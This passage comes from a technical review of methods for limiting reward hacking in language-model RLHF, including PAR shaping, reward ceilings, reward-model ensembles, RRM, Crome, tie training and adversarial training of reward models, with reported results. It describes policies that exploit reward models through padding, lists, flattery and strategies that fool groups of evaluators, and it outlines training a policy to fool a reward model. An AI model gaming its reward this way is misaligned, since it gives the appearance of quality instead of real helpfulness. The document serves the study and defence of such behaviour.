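$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{\exp\big(r_{\mathrm{PAR}}(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(r_{\mathrm{PAR}}(x,y')/\beta\big)\Big]$$

The reward is at most 1, so the numerator is at most $\exp(1/\beta)$. The reward is never negative, so $Z(x)$ is an average of numbers that are all at least 1. The optimal policy therefore cannot make any answer more than $\exp(1/\beta)$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. Taking logarithms and averaging shows that the KL divergence is at most $1/\beta$. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit for methods that steer a language model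 token by token. For a reward between 0 and $B$ and answers of up to $T$ tokens, the divergence is at most $TB/\beta$.

These limits only matter if $\beta$ is fairly large. Fu and colleagues compared shaping methods at $\beta = 0.005$, where the factor is $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$. To keep it below 100, $\beta$ would have to be at least 0.22. At $\beta = 0.005$, the optimal policy would exploit padding even where the sigmoid is nearly flat. If padding raises a response's centred score from 4 to 5, the reward rises by 0.011. When the reference model assigns equal probability to the padded and unpadded versions, that increase makes the padded one about 10 times as likely ($e^{2.26}$) under the optimal policy. Any protection in their experiments must therefore come mostly from how training proceeds, since it stops long before the optimum.

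### The ranking stays the same

The sigmoid is an increasing function, so shaping doesn't change which of two answers scores higher. In the earlier length example, answer A scored 1.0 and the longer answer B scored 1.5, and subtracting a length bonus put A first. If the reference answer scores 1.0, PAR gives A a reward of 0.50 and B a reward of 0.62, so B remains first. Averaging over several reference answers doesn't change the order either, because an average of increasing functions is also increasing.

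Best-of-N selection therefore returns the same answer with or without PAR. DPO training on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers is also unchanged. PAR leaves the bias in place and reduces its effect only when an algorithm uses the size of the reward.

The pull weakens only where the shaped reward rises more slowly than the original score. Wang, Lin and colleagues use a related formula, $B\,\sigma(\alpha(r - m))$, with a threshold $m$ that they compute separately for each prompt. PAR with one reference answer is the case $B = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $m = r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Wang, Lin and colleagues used $B = 10$ and $\alpha = 2$ in one experiment. With these values, raising a score from the threshold to one point above it adds 3.8 to the reward, provided the sampled scores span at least 10 points. This reward is bounded, but near the threshold it would make a bias almost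 four times as strong.

They were solving a different problem, in which they treat the score as correct and the language model as biased, so they chose a steep curve to overcome the KL penalty. In their example, a language model gives a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 raises this to 69%. If the score rewards padding too highly, the same method will promote padded answers.

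Their experiments with plain ceilings are more relevant to reward hacking. They steered Qwen3-8B with ARGS, a decoding method that uses the reward model to help choose each token. Giving the reward more weight raised the scores, but GPT-4 judged the steered answers at least as good as the unsteered ones less than 40% of the time. With a ceiling of 2 on the reward per token, this reward hacking did not occur. However, a ceiling also erases the difference between good and excellent answers. With another decoding method, a ceiling lowered the average score from 3.10 to 2.96, barely above the unsteered model's 2.95.

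### The comparison on Gemma2-2B

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other methods by training Gemma2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, with PPO. Besides min-max and log-sigmoid shaping, they tested these alternatives:

- Standardisation subtracts the running mean of the scores and divides by their standard deviation.
- Clipping cuts off any score more than one standard deviation from the running mean.
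- WARM averages the weights of several reward models into one.
- ODIN uses only its quality score.

The table shows the policies after one pass through the training prompts. The length-adjusted win rate is against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. DeepSeek-V3 also scored the policies from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

| Method | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
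|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| *Starting model* | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardisation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |

A win rate near zero means training destroyed the policy. One policy trained on the unshaped score wrote about "sculpting celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks" when asked for slides about chip design in aerospace. The table mainly shows which methods prevented such a collapse throughout the run. The gap between PAR and min-max is under 4 points, but it grew during a second pass of training, when PAR's win rate stayed high and those of min-max and WARM declined.

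ODIN's policy wrote the longest answers. ODIN makes its quality score uncorrelated with length on the training data, but the score may not stay uncorrelated once the policy has moved far from that data. Clipping also failed, even though it limits the reward. This is probably because its limits, unlike the fixed ceiling that helped in the earlier test, follow the running mean and so rise with the policy's scores. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that with min-max scaling, a single extreme score can squeeze all the others into a narrow range. If scores span 10 points and one outlier extends the range to 50, a one-point improvement adds 0.02 to the reward instead of 0.1.

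The comparison provides little evidence about particular biases. The model trained with PAR gave answers a third longer than the starting model's, and nobody measured whether they contained more lists, flattery or false confidence. The code also subtracted a penalty from the rewards of answers above a length limit before shaping, so PAR's results partly reflect a correction for a named bias, length.

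The evidence is also narrow, because it comes from one small model, one dataset and one reward model with an accuracy of about 70%. The same judge rated every method, and it may share biases with the reward model. Fu and colleagues checked a different judge, GPT-5-nano, against two of the researchers on 200 comparisons from another dataset. The two researchers preferred the PAR policy's answer in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. But this check did not include the other shaping methods, so it cannot confirm their order in the table.

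Every policy was also evaluated at the same point in training. A developer who had stopped the unshaped run early would have obtained a much better policy than the one in the table. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is giving developers more time to stop training before the policy deteriorates.

### A weaker effect without a critic

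Fu and colleagues compared PAR with the unshaped score for four language models on HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset. Training with PPO on the unshaped score led to reward hacking in three of them, and the win rates of Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed. PAR prevented this. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved steadily with or without PAR.

The results were much less favourable with GRPO, which has no critic. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on the unshaped score lowered the win rate from about 68% to 52% while the score continued to rise. With PAR, the win rate also fell as the score rose, but it ended at about 62%. DPO, trained directly on the preference pairs, reached about 74%. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the final win rate was 84% with the unshaped score and 81% with PAR.

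Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that PAR works largely by stabilising the critic. GRPO's arithmetic suggests another reason. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes an advantage for each one:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If a group has two answers with centred scores of 4 and 5, PAR turns these into 0.982 and 0.993. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of this smaller gap, so the advantages are −1 and 1, as they would be without shaping. In larger groups PAR still changes the relative spacing of the answers, but it no longer reduces the overall size of the advantages on a prompt where every answer scores high.

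This limits PAR's practical value, because critic-free methods dominate current practice, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

### Ensembles and averaged weights

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) point out that taking the mean offers limited protection, since one model's large error can still raise it. Taking the minimum is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. A third option subtracts a penalty from the mean for disagreement between the models, measured by the variance or standard deviation of their scores.

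The table applies these rules to three invented answers, each scored by five reward models.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fools one member | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Fools all members | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the sound one, and the two cautious rules reverse that order. All three rules rank the third answer first. Unlike PAR, an ensemble can change the ranking and therefore the result of best-of-N selection, but only if its members' scores differ.

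Bradley–Terry training determines each prompt's scores only up to a constant, so the lowest score in an ensemble may simply come from the member with the lowest constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a small training penalty that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero. Subtracting the score of a reference answer, as PAR does, would also remove the constants.

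Ensembles take a lot of memory and computation because several large networks have to score every answer. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) notes that even ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a shared network, still need extra memory and computation. Ensembles that share everything except the final layer need less, but *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking.

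WARM averages the weights of several reward models into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one member. In the Gemma2-2B comparison, Fu and colleagues averaged five reward models trained with different learning rates and random seeds. Averaging may cancel out quirks of individual members, but it also discards their disagreement, so a developer can no longer take the minimum of their scores or penalise the spread.

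### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 model at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 had nearly the same accuracy. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

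Ensembles made use of these differences. In a summarisation task, reward models selected the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared the selections with summaries from the starting policy. The selected summaries scored higher 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90% with one that varied the pretraining seed. The larger model had trained on the same preferences, so it may have missed errors it shared with the smaller models. Combining the ensemble's scores by mean, median or a more cautious rule made little difference.

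The ensembles did not prevent several obvious reward hacks. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were formatted as lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained against individual ensemble members showed the same tendencies.

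Training ensemble members with different random seeds only makes them differ where the data leave the answer open. If annotators chose longer answers more often, every member learns from that same imbalance. When the data cannot distinguish a shortcut from quality, similar networks trained in the same way often learn the same shortcut. An ensemble could expose it if some members learned the real signal instead. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, and optimisation can push a policy into regions where all members err in the same direction.

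Later evidence suggests that combining different evaluators does not solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on maths problems using the combined judgements of several language models. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the combined reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, which is measured against known answers and so needs no further judge, fell. The policy had found strategies that worked on the evaluators as a group.

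### Biases at ordinary scores

PAR and ceilings rely on a reward model's errors lying mainly at high scores, and ensembles rely on errors lying where models disagree. None of these methods requires a developer to name a bias, but a particular bias may not fit the pattern that a method relies on. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested have conflicting length biases, so in an ensemble their scores for padded answers would differ. A developer could penalise that disagreement or, in adversarial training, use it to find bad answers.

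But all five penalise hedging, so an ensemble would reproduce that bias. PAR would not help much either, because hedged and unhedged versions of an ordinary answer both have centred scores near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest and a difference in score changes the reward most.

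## Adding training pairs whose labels follow from their construction

Data augmentation changes the preference data, unlike capping a reward or averaging several reward models. It adds pairs that need no annotator because their construction determines the label. For a question about tax, for example, an answer about tax is better than one about volcanoes, whatever the length or format of either. Such pairs differ in many surface features at once, so they can weaken biases that the developer never identified.

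### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Liu and colleagues started this line of work in 2024 with the robust reward model (RRM), which they derived from a causal graph of what determines a preference label. In this graph, the prompt and the two answers determine the contextual signal $S$, while the two answers alone determine the artifact $A$, such as a difference in length. The label $C$ depends on $S$ but, in a sound reward model, not directly on $A$, so once $S$ is fixed, $A$ gives no further information about $C$.

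To produce data with this property, RRM gives each prompt six answers: its own chosen and rejected answers, plus the chosen and rejected answers of two other prompts picked at random. Six answers form 15 pairs, which RRM labels by three rules:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the annotators' label stands. This is the one original pair.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that answer wins, even if the annotators had rejected it. There are eight such pairs.
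- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie, and the reward model should give each answer a probability of one half. There are six of these.

Suppose bold type appears independently in 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected answers. The table gives the expected number of pairs per prompt in which only one answer has bold type.

| Pairs | Bold only in the winner | Bold only in the loser | Ratio |
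|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 to 1 |
| One off-topic answer (8) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 to 1 |
| Both kinds (9) | 2.64 | 2.04 | 1.3 to 1 |

In the middle row, the winner is the prompt's chosen answer half of the time and its rejected answer the other half, so it has bold type in 50% of cases. The loser also has bold type in 50% of cases. Bold type therefore doesn't predict which answer wins in these pairs, and pooling them with the originals reduces the imbalance from 16:1 to about 1.3:1.

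### Why the bias can survive

A neural network can treat on-topic and off-topic answers differently, so the pooled ratio need not determine its bonus for bold type. Suppose a reward model gives every on-topic answer a large bonus, adds 2.8 points if an on-topic answer has bold type, and scores every off-topic answer zero. The bold bonus that best fits the original pairs is 2.8, the natural logarithm of 16. This model ranks all eight off-topic pairs correctly and gives both answers in every tie the same score, so none of the added pairs lowers the bold bonus and the full bias remains.

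A simpler model, which gives every answer with bold type the same bonus whether or not it is on topic, would lose most of the bias. On average, 3.4 of the six ties have bold type in only one answer, and any bonus raises the loss on those. If relevance decides the off-topic pairs, a bonus of 0.3 best balances the original pairs against the ties. So the same data can remove about nine tenths of a bias or none of it, depending on which function the network learns.

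The paper's Proposition 3.2 makes a stronger claim, that there is no causal arrow from $A$ to $C$ if a reward model trains on both the original and the augmented pairs. The proof is by contradiction. An arrow would break two independence conditions that the augmented pairs satisfy. But the training data still includes the original pairs, with their ratio of 16 to 1, and if annotators rewarded bold type, the arrow exists in the labels of those pairs. One of the conditions, that $A$ is independent of $C$ once both answers are fixed, also holds trivially if the answers fully determine the artifact, because $A$ is then a constant. The proposition describes how the added pairs were made and doesn't guarantee anything about the trained network.

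In practice, networks seem to behave more like the simpler model. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen answers in the training data, then trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on that data. Next, they added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of the answers sampled from a language model, and used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64. The RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. All the candidates were on topic, so a model that had learned to favor the phrase only in relevant answers would still have favored it here. A second experiment with emojis gave the same result. Both artifacts are crude, though, and may be easier to unlearn than a preference for confident wording.

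### Which pairs survive the filter

Liu and colleagues trained on only some of the 15 pairs. Their 700,000 original pairs yield 9.8 million new ones, most of them too easy to be useful. They ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where the predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. They kept roughly a third of the pairs they checked, which brought the total to 2.4 million with the originals included.

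The filter keeps an off-topic pair only when the ordinary reward model gave the on-topic answer a probability of 80% or less. If that model scores bold type too highly, this will happen most often when the off-topic answer is the one in bold. The surviving pairs therefore tend to oppose the first model's biases, without anyone having to list them. If the survivors were a random sample, bold type would still favour the winner by about 2.5 to 1 in the example. The length statistics fit this explanation. Chosen answers were longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but in the filtered data they are shorter on average than the rejected ones.

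### What RRM achieved

RRM raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it from 80.61% to 84.15%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat pairs, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that maths and code contain fewer artifacts of this kind. These reward models are pairwise, meaning they read both answers together and output the probability that the first is better, instead of scoring each answer separately.

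The researchers also used each reward model to label answers for DPO training. The table compares the resulting policies, with win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
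| RRM without ties | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

The length-controlled win rate rose by 19 points but the raw win rate by only 2, so the policy mainly learned to win as often with much shorter answers. Best-of-N selection gives stronger evidence that quality also improved. With 64 candidates, RRM raised the raw win rate from 57.6% to 63.0% while the average answer shrank from 2,992 to 1,770 characters.

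RRM also had higher win rates than ODIN on both measures, although only ODIN was designed specifically to reduce length bias. Leaving out the ties made almost no difference, even though they accounted for most of the effect in the worked example. The off-topic pairs that remained after filtering therefore probably matter more in practice than that example suggests.

The labelling rules assume that qualities a reader can judge without seeing the prompt should not affect how answers are ranked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that safety is an exception. In four of the eight off-topic pairs, a rejected answer becomes the winner, which could reward an unsafe reply, and a tie may rate a safe answer and a dangerous one equally. They suggest filtering such pairs with a separate safety model. The same objection applies to fluency, which improves an answer to any prompt.

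RRM also misses some biases that are visible only with the prompt. Whether an answer flatters the user's mistaken opinion depends on what the user wrote, so this flattery counts as part of the contextual signal and an off-topic tie cannot isolate it.

### Crome: listing what makes an answer good

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, by Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, adds on-topic pairs to this recipe. Their method, Crome, does not ask the developer to list biases. It asks a language model to list the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy or relevance, and proceeds in four steps:

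1. The language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) identifies the quality attributes that matter for the question.
2. It rewrites an answer to change one attribute and leave the rest alone. An improved version wins against its original, and a degraded version loses.
3. Crome puts pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. As in RRM, a filter keeps the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

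Training uses the standard loss for pairs with a winner. For a tie with a score difference of $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is lowest, at 0.69, when both answers have the same score. A difference of two points raises it to 1.13.

The rewritten pairs separate quality from length, which ordinary comparisons do not. In an earlier example, each unit of quality $S$ came with two units of length $A$, so the scores $3S$, $S + A$ and $1.5A$ fitted every label equally well. When one answer is better by one unit of quality and both have the same length, the three scores give the better answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.73 and 0.50, so training on such pairs favours $3S$.

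In real rewrites, an answer that loses its explanation also gets shorter. Pairing both versions with an unrelated question and labeling them a tie is meant to compensate for this. Suppose the language model degrades an answer about aspirin and shortens it by a third. Both versions are worthless as answers to a question about chess openings, so the pair gets a tie label, which trains the reward model to ignore the difference in length.

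Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, the method learns a reward whose error depends mainly on the number of quality attributes and grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant ones. The proof assumes that rewrites are perfect and that irrelevant attributes never change in response to quality attributes. In practice they do change, which is part of the reason the method includes pairs labelled as ties.

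### Crome's results

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B and trained on the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Reward model | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
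| Bradley–Terry, RRM | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Bradley–Terry, Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Crome gains most over RRM on safety. On difficult chat pairs, where style misleads reward models most, it is about a point better with one design and three points worse with the other. Some of the improvement may therefore be knowledge passed on by Gemini, which has to recognise a harmful answer or a faulty proof to write one. A test of this replaced Gemini with the weaker, open model Gemma-3-27B-IT, and Crome still beat RRM, by 85.2% to 82.5%. The test only partly rules out this explanation, because Gemma is three times the size of the reward model it helps to train.

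The same experiment shows how much of the gain is robustness. The reWordBench benchmark of harmless rewrites had not been released yet, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it with 23 transformations.

| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 25.6% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 21.6% |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 20.3% |

Crome has the highest accuracy on both the altered and the unaltered pairs, but alteration reduces its accuracy by almost as large a share as it does RRM's. Measured by that relative loss, most of the improvement in robustness is already present in RRM. The results were similar with Gemini as the rewriter. Crome scored higher on 21 of the 23 transformations, but its relative drop in accuracy was 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for RRM.

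In the best-of-N test, Gemma-2-9B-IT generated N answers to each of the 2,985 RewardBench prompts, each reward model selected one, and GPT-4 compared the selected answers. With four candidates, Crome's choice beat the ordinary reward model's in 28.1% of comparisons, lost in 13.9% and tied in the rest. With 32 candidates, it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. The researchers argue that large N exposes rare artifacts and that Crome is more robust to them. But excluding ties, Crome won about two thirds of comparisons at every N, against both the ordinary model and RRM. If Crome had an advantage on rare artifacts, that share should have grown with N.

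The safety results support their argument better. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, selection with Crome let fewer harmful answers through, and its advantage grew with N. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed about the same. Crome also selected more correct solutions on GSM8K.

Srivastava and colleagues tried several kinds of tie, and all of them did better than the rewritten pairs alone. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench average. On reWordBench the best ties were on topic. To make them, the language model rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content but kept the rejected answer's style. We would expect this result if reward models partly learn to check relevance first, since only an on-topic tie penalises a bias that applies to on-topic answers.

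### Attributes left off the list

Crome spares the developer from predicting biases, but it relies on a language model to list the attributes that make an answer good. An attribute missing from the list gets no rewritten pairs, so the reward model learns about it only from the original comparisons. This is likely to hurt answers that express honest uncertainty, because reward models already penalise hedges, and no new pair corrects that if "states its uncertainty" is not on the list. The rewrites could even make this bias worse. A language model asked to improve an answer's clarity may well delete the caveats, and Crome would then label the overconfident version as the winner.

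The rewriter's habits can also bias the training pairs. Its text is preferred in the improved pairs and rejected in the degraded ones, so authorship alone does not predict the label as long as both kinds are equally common after filtering. Length is harder to balance because improved answers will tend to be longer than their originals and degraded ones shorter. Both kinds of pair therefore favour the longer answer, and only the ties counteract this.

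### Tie training

RRM and Crome mix ties with other pairs, which makes it hard to tell what the ties contribute. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) study ties by themselves in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They collect pairs of equally good answers, pick the "winner" of each at random, and add the pairs to the training data without changing the loss function.

Random labels reduce a bias because the loss has a larger gradient when the model is confidently wrong than when it is confidently right. Suppose a reward model scores the longer of two equally good answers two points higher. Training pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.12 if the random label marks the longer answer as better, and down with a strength of 0.88 if it marks the shorter one. On average, the gap shrinks until it reaches zero.

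The theory covers scores that are weighted sums of features, some causal (they determine quality) and some spurious. Moya and colleagues analyse DPO, but the same mathematics describes a linear reward model. Let $d$ be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, $\mu$ the average of $d$, and $\Sigma$ the average of $dd^\top$. As long as score differences are small, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, and with the KL coefficient absorbed into the weights $\theta$, training settles where

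$$\Sigma\,\theta = 2\mu$$

A simple example has one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length. Both diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are 1 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.8, so the two features are strongly correlated. On average, chosen answers exceed rejected ones by 0.05 in quality and 0.045 in length. Solving the equation gives quality a weight of 0.078 and length a weight of 0.028, although length has no value.

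The weight on length arises because the lead in length is very slightly above 0.04, which is 0.8 times the lead in quality. At exactly 0.04, the weight would be zero. This happens when annotators respond only to quality, with the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Moya and colleagues prove only that spurious features *generically* receive some weight, so their theorem allows for such cases. Any excess is a property of the data source, so a larger sample from the same source reproduces it.

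Now let ties make up a share $1-\alpha$ of the data. Their answers differ in length but not in quality, and random labels make their average difference zero. They therefore enlarge only the length entry of $\Sigma$:

$$\big(\alpha\Sigma + (1-\alpha)\Sigma_{\mathrm{tie}}\big)\,\theta = 2\alpha\mu$$

If half the data are ties and their length entry is also 1, the weight on length falls from 0.028 to 0.007. The weight on quality rises from 0.078 to 0.094, because length no longer accounts for part of quality's effect. Ordinary regularisation would shrink both weights.

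Moya and colleagues' guarantees apply only when score differences are small and a further stability condition holds, but they also tested the method where these conditions do not hold. A small neural network trained on ordinary pairs was right only about 25% of the time when the spurious correlation was reversed. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, adds that growing the dataset from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%.

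They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the size of the lobby and the number of employees correlated almost perfectly with which hotel was better.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
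| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties that differ strongly in irrelevant details | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With ties that differ little | 91% | 82% | 77% |

Both kinds of tie helped when the correlation was removed or reversed. On the original distribution, the ties that differ little lowered accuracy by about a point, and the others did not. It is less clear how many ties are needed, because the paper's setting implies that 70% of the data were ties, while the post gives 30%. The post reports that 10% already reduced the spurious weights substantially in some experiments. The evidence all comes from a small model and synthetic preferences, and the hotel model was a policy, not a reward model, so the effect on a large reward model is an extrapolation.

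### Choosing and finding ties

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) examines which ties are worth training on. Training on a tie changes the model in proportion to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the model's current score difference between the two answers, so a tie has no effect if the model already scores them equally. The simplest rule is therefore to train on ordinary pairs first, score all candidate ties, and keep those with the largest differences. If the ties vary in the same directions as the ordinary data, this is the best rule that uses only scores.

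On a version of the hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a second task, where safe answers usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test, accuracy was 68.4% with the chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones. RRM's filter applies much the same rule. It keeps a tie only if the first reward model gives one answer a probability of at least 70%, equivalent to a score difference of at least 0.85.

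Selecting the tied pairs with the largest score differences carries a risk that these experiments could not expose. A large difference may mean that the reward model is biased, or that the two answers were never equally good. In the hotel task, a program replaced only the irrelevant fields of each profile. If a language model made the ties instead, the selection would also include rewrites that damaged the answer, and training would teach the reward model to ignore the damage. Both tasks also relied on editing a feature already known to be irrelevant, so the bias still had to be identified in advance. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties.

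The post suggests two sources that need no such list. First, annotators can mark answers as about equally good. According to the post, some companies probably already allow this but then discard the pairs. The creators of RRM's training dataset, for example, had deleted pairs with similar scores because they considered them likely to be mislabelled. Second, a language model can change an answer in many ways at once, and annotators or another model can check that its quality is the same.

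Either way, the result depends on who judges equality. In the comments on the post, a reader describes a case where the preference labels came from quick judgements and the ties can come only from more careful ones. The reply agrees that ties can then remove only the errors that careful inspection corrects.

### Consistency under paraphrase

An answer and its paraphrase form an on-topic tie, so there is no need to search for two equally good answers. Consistency training penalises the difference $\Delta$ between their scores, often by squaring it. When $\Delta$ is small, the squared penalty is nearly the same as adding ties, because the tie loss is approximately $0.69 + \Delta^2/8$.

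Wu and colleagues, who created reWordBench, are among those who use paraphrases this way. Srivastava and colleagues tested paraphrase ties inside Crome. These ties worked better than no ties, but ties under unrelated questions did better on RewardBench, and matching the rejected answer's content to the chosen one did better on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues say this is because a paraphrase can accidentally change the content and because the variation it introduces is unlike what a reward model is given in use.

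Training on faithful paraphrases also leaves many biases uncorrected. A faithful paraphrase keeps hedges, because they are part of the meaning, and usually keeps the approximate length and degree of agreement with the user. The method should therefore reduce sensitivity to wording and typos much more than it reduces the penalty on hedging or the reward for flattery.

### Pairs aimed at a named bias

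Developers can also build training pairs to counter a known bias, as in the OffsetBias dataset. In each pair, the better answer lacks the feature that the reward model overrates. For example, a short correct answer can be paired with a long wrong one.

Each such pair corrects its bias faster than a tie does. If we ignore the difference in quality and the feature adds 0.2 points to a score, an aimed pair pushes that bonus down with a strength of 0.55, while a tie does so with an average strength of only 0.05. If the feature adds 4 points, the strengths are 0.98 and 0.48. The post on tie training acknowledges that aimed pairs do more per example, especially once a bias is small.

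The post's counterargument is that ties stop changing the reward model once its bonus for length reaches zero, because the pushes from a tie's two possible labels then cancel. An aimed pair keeps pushing and can turn a preference for length into an aversion. There is evidence of such overshooting. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were trained on data curated to counter length bias, and they penalised correct solutions for being wordy. When Wang and colleagues reweighted their training pairs to improve results on a style benchmark, the reward model began to favour short refusals of harmless questions.

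Training data that targets particular biases also does less to reduce other biases. In the HARVE experiments, fine-tuning on pairs that illustrated a few chosen flaws helped much more with those flaws than with others. Similarly, Skywork-Llama-8B was still biased against hedging after training on curated data.

RRM and Crome should in principle correct a wider range of biases, but their main results do not cover the biases that would test this best, namely the penalty on hedging and the preference for agreeing with a mistaken user. RRM's main results cover length, a stock phrase and emojis, and Crome's cover reworded text, harmful requests and maths.

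All these methods also depend on the available answers. Ties can reduce the weight on a feature only if some of the tied answers differ in it. Length and formatting vary in any collection of answers, so cross-prompt pairs and general rewrites will cover them. But triple spaces between words, which Skywork-Llama-8B rewarded on political questions, rarely occur in ordinary text, so even millions of ties could include no pair that differs in them.

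## Training on answers that fool the reward model

Adversarial training creates new answers instead of relying on those already available. A language model learns to write answers that the reward model overrates, and the developer adds them to the preference data as rejected answers. The developer does not have to specify the flaw in advance. The hard part is telling which high-scoring answers are bad without human labels.

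### A second reward model as a check

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model for this. Their method, Adv-RM, looks for answers that the target model $r_1$ scores highly and the second model $r_2$ scores low. After rescaling both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they train an adversarial policy with reinforcement learning to maximise

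$$r_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for answers the language model gave to the same prompt before any policy training. The constant $C$, set at 25, makes answers below the threshold worth less than those above it. The tested values of $\lambda$ were 8, 10 and 12.

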